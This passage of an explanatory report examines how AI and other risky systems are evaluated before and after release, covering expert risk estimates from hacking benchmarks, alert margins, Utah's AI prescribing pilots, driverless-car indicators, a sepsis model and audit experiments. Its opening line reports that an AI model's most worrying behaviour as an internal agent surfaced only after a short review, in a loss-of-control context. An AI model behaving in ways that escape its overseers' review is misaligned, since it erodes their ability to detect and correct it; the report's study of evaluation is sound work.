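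Long tasks are generally hard to evaluate with short tests. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it more widely as an agent inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

### Turning scores into probabilities

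A government deciding how much to spend on preventing an attack needs to know how likely one is, and a test score doesn't provide that. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, has tried to estimate such likelihoods from test scores by asking experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray et al., 2025) describes a pilot study in which experts looked at results from Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and estimated probabilities for steps in an attack.

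Such estimates usually break the harm into parts that are easier to think about:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt two attacks a year, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, and a successful attack costs $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If experts believe that a model able to solve the hacking problems in a certain benchmark would raise the chance of success to 8%, the expected damage rises to $16 million. The increase from 5% to 8% is entirely the experts' estimate, because the benchmark only tests whether the model can solve the problems.

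Breaking the estimate into parts opens each assumption to argument, but the errors in the parts multiply. If an estimate has five parts and experts are typically wrong by a factor of 3 on each, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about 12 when the errors are independent. An expert who is too pessimistic by a factor of 3 on all five parts will be wrong by a factor of 243. Two sensible people can therefore disagree a hundredfold about the risk after seeing the same test score. Averaging experts' estimates doesn't correct a mistaken belief that they all share.

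Outcomes that would test such estimates are missing, but researchers can check how well experts predict the results of experiments. Before the Active Site trial, a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted how many people would complete the core tasks, and the trial's designers made their own assumptions to decide how many people to recruit:

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
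| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Both groups were much too optimistic about what novices with AI would achieve. They may also have overestimated the benefit of AI, but the trial is inconclusive on this because its confidence interval barely includes the 2.25-fold effect the forecasters predicted.

In cybersecurity, experts have erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI progress. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded the revised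 trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Experts overestimated in one field and underestimated in the other, so an evaluator can't adjust every forecast in the same direction. Expert estimates are still useful for finding which assumption matters most, and therefore what to measure next, but they are too uncertain to justify a claim that a model's risk is below some precise figure.

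### Alert levels and safety margins

Since nobody knows exactly where the danger begins, developers set an alert level below it. A model that reaches the alert level triggers more testing or stronger safeguards, ideally before one reaches the danger level. The margin between the two levels has to allow for progress between tests, the time it takes to build safeguards, and tests that understate what a model can do. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, called for testing models each time the effective computing power used in training grew fourfold. It set a target margin of sixfold so that a model could not become dangerous between tests.

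The usual objection is that the margin is itself a guess. Anthropic could measure computing power, but nobody knew how much more dangerous a sixfold increase would make a model. AISI's changing estimates show how much this matters. Suppose a company needs six months to build safeguards, and it defines the danger level as the ability to complete hacking tasks of a certain length. If that length doubles every D months, it will grow by a factor of 2^(6/D) while the company is working:

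| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Highest safe alert level |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025 estimate) | 1.7 times | 59% of the danger level |
| 4.7 months (February 2026 estimate) | 2.4 times | 41% of the danger level |

A company that had chosen 59% in November would have learned three months later that its margin was too small. With the revised doubling time, its models would take about three and a half months to go from the alert level to the danger level, and the safeguards would arrive two and a half months late. The calculation also assumes that the danger level is known, but that level is a judgement about how capable a model has to be before attackers can do serious harm with it.

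The objection is a good reason to distrust a precise margin, but some margin is still needed, because an alert level set at the danger level would certainly trigger too late. The objection also suggests choosing a wide margin and revising it whenever progress is faster than forecast. However, a wide margin delays models that would have been harmless and keeps useful tools from people who defend computer networks.

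Developers can partly avoid the problem by taking precautions once they no longer have good evidence that a model is below a dangerous level of capability. They don't have to know exactly where the danger begins to do this. When early tests of its Astra model gave strong results, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level and stepped up its testing of safeguards and security without waiting for confirmation.

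That evidence runs out once a model passes every available test of a necessary ability, as the best models are close to doing in cybersecurity. The safety of a release then depends mostly on how well its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. The Zero Energy runs don't measure this, because AISI had switched the safeguards off.

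## Releasing in stages and checking the indicator against what happens

In a staged release, a small group uses the system first, so a wrong prediction harms fewer people. Evaluators can then check the indicator against early outcomes before the next group joins.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Nolla Health, a digital health company, began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne creams to adults who haven't seen a doctor. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the system chooses from a list of approved treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages:

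| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards | 8 weeks |
| 3 | All later patients | A physician reviews a sample, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician | – |

To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI, and no serious adverse events (medical harms such as a reaction that puts someone in hospital). For the third stage, ABC News describes a 10% sample each month, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly sample. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot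 lasts 12 months and the state does not endorse the product.

The first stage tests the indicator, because physicians compare the AI's choices with their own judgement, but it can't show what would happen if the AI worked alone. If the AI chose a dangerous treatment, the physicians would block it and the patient would not be harmed. Four weeks without an adverse event would therefore show only that patients are safe when two physicians check the AI's work.

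The agreement target is fairly demanding. A system that physicians would agree with 90% of the time in the long run has only about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100 cases. But physicians who see the AI's suggestion first may go along with it. The company could check for this by asking some of them to choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice.

### What an error-free run would establish

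By the 3/N rule, if 100 patients are treated without a serious error, we can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is no higher than 3%. With 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%. If those 500 include the first 100, only 400 received prescriptions without a physician's approval, so the limit for the AI working alone is 0.75%.

A serious reaction that affects 1 patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among 500 patients. That may be acceptable for acne creams, since patients can stop using them and serious reactions are uncommon. Five hundred patients would be far too few for a drug such as a blood thinner, where a wrong dose can kill.

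Sampling makes rare errors harder to find. Suppose the app treats 5,000 people in the third stage and makes a serious error with five of them. A random 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. Reviewing every reported side effect is a better safeguard, but it depends on patients reporting them.

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that, according to the company's medical adviser, patients have weekly check-ins and the company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. The state receives monthly reports on the number of patients and any outcomes the company observes. These reports should show whether patients' skin improves, though acne treatments often take two or three months to work and the first stage can end after four weeks. Without a comparison group, they can't show whether the patients would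 have done better with a dermatologist. The company could find out by randomly assigning some applicants to see a physician by video.

An earlier Utah pilot shows why the indicator is worth checking again after release. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. According to company data at launch, the AI's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases (Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026)). ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions, and with 97% after a second physician's review.

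The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the fall is large enough to need an explanation. The reviewers were also the company's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that is weak evidence of safety while physicians are still checking the decisions.

### Early measures of driving and later crashes

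Most of the evidence about which early measures predict crashes still comes from human drivers, although driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles.

The indicator researchers have studied longest is the near-crash, in which someone has to brake or swerve sharply to avoid a collision. The 100-Car study recorded volunteers' everyday driving around Washington, including 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. A 2010 report for NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, tested whether near-crashes could replace crashes when estimating how much a behaviour, such as looking away from the road, raises the risk of a crash. Including near-crashes made the estimates more precise but too low. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* supports using near-crashes of high or moderate severity.

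Hard braking also predicts crashes to some extent. Virginia Tech's *Driver safety at forefront of VTTI research on hard-braking* (2021) reports that researchers with data from thousands of drivers and more than a million hours on the road found it useful for identifying the most dangerous drivers. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) found that stretches of road with more hard braking also had more crashes.

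These results may not carry over to software. A person who brakes hard has often noticed a danger late, but software might brake hard because it has mistaken a plastic bag for an obstacle. A developer could reduce hard braking by making the car slower to react, which would improve the indicator but might cause crashes. Comparisons between drivers or roads also don't show that reducing hard braking through a software change will reduce crashes. Showing that would require trial-level evidence.

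Disengagements have weaker support. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a report for Britain's transport department, Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) expect disengagements to reveal useful information but acknowledge that no one has established that they correlate with crashes. A driverless taxi also has no one to take over, so the disengagement count from testing has no direct equivalent after release.

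Developers can get closer to the outcome by simulating what the car would have done if a test driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports 47 collisions, 18 real and 29 simulated, over 6.1 million miles with test drivers. Scanlon and colleagues (2021) also tested Waymo's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the vehicle that had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other vehicle.

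The later crash record supports the same conclusion. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo researchers, compared crash rates over the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%) and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The company's mileage has since grown almost fivefold.

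Simulation therefore predicted the right direction for one company. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether simulated collisions predict differences between companies or software versions. No published study appears to have checked whether a driverless fleet's near-crashes or hard braking predict its crashes. Waymo could check this by comparing these measures with crashes across its cities, much as cancer researchers split a few large trials by treatment centre.

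### Using leading and lagging measures together

Perren and colleagues argue that a regulator needs both leading indicators and crash data. A small fleet has too few crashes to prove that it is safe, but nobody can know how well near-crashes, hard braking and traffic violations predict a new vehicle's crashes until the vehicle is on the road. The regulator should therefore start collecting both kinds of data as soon as possible and use the crashes to test the leading indicators.

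Crash counts can also reveal a dangerous fleet quickly. At the human rate in Phoenix, a fleet would have about four injury crashes in two million miles. The chance that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have 12 or more is less than 1 in 1,000.

Perren and colleagues suggest judging an early measure by investigating what happened each time it triggered a recording. Suppose 10% of the recordings show a collision, 60% a near-collision and 30% a false alarm. They would rate this measure seven times as valuable as a count of collisions alone, because it captures seven times as many relevant events. But this gives a near-collision the same weight as a collision, when the purpose is to learn how much near-collisions reveal about collisions.

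The result also depends on what counts as a near-collision. If each manufacturer sets its own threshold, the threshold can suit the vehicle and the roads, but near-collision counts can't be compared across manufacturers. A common threshold allows comparison but might treat a slow shuttle and a fast taxi alike. Perren and colleagues suggest starting with manufacturers' thresholds and developing common ones as data come in.

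### A sepsis alert that did worse in outside tests

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, offered a model to warn doctors of sepsis and reported that it had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by the time Wong and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

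In a test on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it flagged 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the patients with sepsis, only 7% were both flagged by the model and not promptly given antibiotics by their doctors.

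A later study at the same hospital, Kamran and colleagues' *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), offers an explanation: the model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected an infection. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

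Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The same year, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made clear in guidance that it regards sepsis-warning software as a medical device.

An alert with poor accuracy may still help patients. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested an Epic sepsis alert, paired with a notice to a pharmacist, on 598 emergency patients in Cleveland. Patients randomly assigned to the alert got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. The pharmacist's involvement may explain much of the benefit, but a hospital that looked only at the AUROC would have missed it.

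### Accurate warnings about school dropouts

Wisconsin had the opposite problem, with predictions that ranked students well but may not have helped them. For about a decade, the state's schools have received a score for each student's risk of not graduating, based on information such as test results, attendance and disciplinary record. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found that the scores sorted students accurately by risk.

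To measure the effect on graduation, the researchers compared students whose scores were just above or just below the cutoff for a warning. These students were nearly alike except for the warning. The warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the data were also consistent with no benefit.

A school can know which students are struggling and still lack the tutors or money to help them. Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools need individual scores. Much of the risk depends on which school and district a student attends, so the state could direct help to whole schools and reach the students who need it about as efficiently. The individual scores were predictive but added little to the decision about where to send help.

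### When a warning changes the outcome

Once staff act on a system's predictions, evaluators can no longer judge it simply by whether those predictions come true. Suppose three hospitals each have an alert that flags 100 patients. The figures are invented:

| | Would get worse without extra treatment | Get worse after staff respond | Share of alerts that look correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate alert, effective treatment | 60 | 20 | 20% |
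| Accurate alert, ineffective treatment | 60 | 60 | 60% |
| Less accurate alert, ineffective treatment | 30 | 30 | 30% |

The alert in the first row prevents 40 patients from getting worse, but it looks the least accurate. An evaluator who ranked the alerts by how often they seemed correct would choose the second, which doesn't help any patients.

A harmful system can also appear accurate. *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts how long cancer patients will live. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so doctors might use the prediction to spare them radiotherapy. But if fast-growing tumours respond best to radiotherapy, these patients die earlier than necessary, and their deaths appear to confirm the prediction.

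Developers who retrain a model on such records can build the mistake into the next version. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma patients in the data survived more often because hospitals treated them as urgent cases and often sent them to intensive care. A hospital that sent these patients home on the model's advice would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

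Running the software silently for a randomly chosen group solves much of this problem. Evaluators can check its predictions for that group against what happens under ordinary care, and they can compare the group's outcomes with those of the group that gets alerts to see whether the alerts help. Penda's clinics had such a silent group during their 2025 rollout. This is harder to justify once a hospital has good evidence that the alerts save lives, because it would be withholding useful warnings.

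### Audit experiments

Relying on an indicator can also stop a company from collecting outcome data. Under Schultzberg's release rule, the company runs live tests only on changes with middling offline scores. In the customer-service example, it would release every change that gained at least 2.94 points without measuring the effect on customers.

More data from the middle can't fill this gap. Schultzberg proves that the same live-test results are compatible with any failure rate among the released changes. To fill the gap, the company can run an audit experiment, in which it randomly selects some of the changes it would otherwise release on the offline score alone and runs a live test on each.

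Schultzberg simulated a company whose developers begin to find changes that raise the offline score without helping customers. In each round, the company releases about 19 of 150 proposed changes without a live test. After the problem begins, 31% of those releases do no good or do harm, above the rule's 10% limit.

| | No audits | Audits of 40% of releases |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which monitoring detects the problem | 1.7% | 96% |
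| Releases per simulation that do no good or do harm, after the problem begins | 59 | 23 |

With audits, the company typically discovers the problem three or four rounds after it starts, then returns to live testing. Adding the audit results to the old data and recalculating the threshold instead works less well. It leaves 31 bad releases, because after the change no rule based on the offline score alone can get the failure rate below 21%.

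The right share to audit depends on how often releases happen. Auditing 40% gives this company seven or eight results a round. At the same rate, a clinic network that updates its assistant twice a year would average less than one result a year, so it would have to audit every update.

### What an audit costs when patients could be harmed

Schultzberg describes the drawback as a small split of traffic, which is accurate for a customer-service agent. But in a clinic, patients who don't get a good update lose its benefit.

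Suppose a clinic network expects an update to reduce treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%. Before giving it to another 100,000 patients, the network audits it with 10,800 patients who get the update and a control group of 10,800 who don't. If the prediction is right, withholding the update from the control group leads to 54 more failures. If the update instead raises the rate to 2.5%, the control group avoids 54 failures, and the audit has about a 70% chance of detecting the harm before the wider release causes 500 more.

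| Chance that the update helps | Expected cost of the audit | Expected failures prevented later |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43 | 35 |
| 80% | 32 | 70 |

These figures assume that patients are independent and that the update either helps or harms by half a point. At 90% confidence, the audit costs slightly more than it saves on this update, though it also shows how far the network can trust the indicator next time. At 80%, it is clearly worthwhile. Few clinic networks have enough evidence about an indicator to be 90% sure, so the case for auditing is usually good.

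Auditing rejected updates is much harder to defend, because it means giving patients something the evidence suggests will hurt them. The network could instead test such updates on written cases or run them silently. It should plan any audit so that an independent board can stop it early.

Even with audits, some releases can't be safely checked against what happens. A developer couldn't ethically give a model that might help build a biological weapon to a random half of the public to see whether an attack follows. The developer can release the model first to a small group of vetted users and look for attempts at misuse, but that group is unlikely to include the people the developer is worried about.

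### What the law requires after release

Regulators already require companies to collect some outcomes:

| Rule | Main duty after release | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Track and report serious incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
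| EU Medical Device Regulation | Monitor devices after sale | May 2021 |
| US medical-device reporting | Manufacturers report deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days | 1984 |
| US order on automated-vehicle crashes | Companies report specified crashes, the most serious within five days | June 2021, revised June 2025 |

The AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also provides for monitoring self-driving vehicles in use, and the government has aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

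American law also covers medical software that changes after approval. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future updates along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those updates without a new application if it follows the plan's testing methods. In January 2025, the FDA issued nonbinding draft guidance that encourages manufacturers to monitor how AI devices perform in use.

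These duties apply only to products that the rules cover. Utah can waive its own laws for a pilot but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor, asked in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review. If it isn't, the federal duty to report injuries from devices wouldn't apply, and the company's monthly reports to the state would be the main official record of harm.

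Most of the American rules also collect incident reports without the information needed to interpret them. A crash report doesn't include how many miles the fleet drove, and an injury report doesn't include how many patients used the device without trouble. An official has to get those totals from the company to calculate a rate, and also needs the scores the company relied on before release to test an indicator. None of the rules in the table requires a randomized comparison, so a company can meet its reporting duties without learning whether its indicator predicted the outcome.
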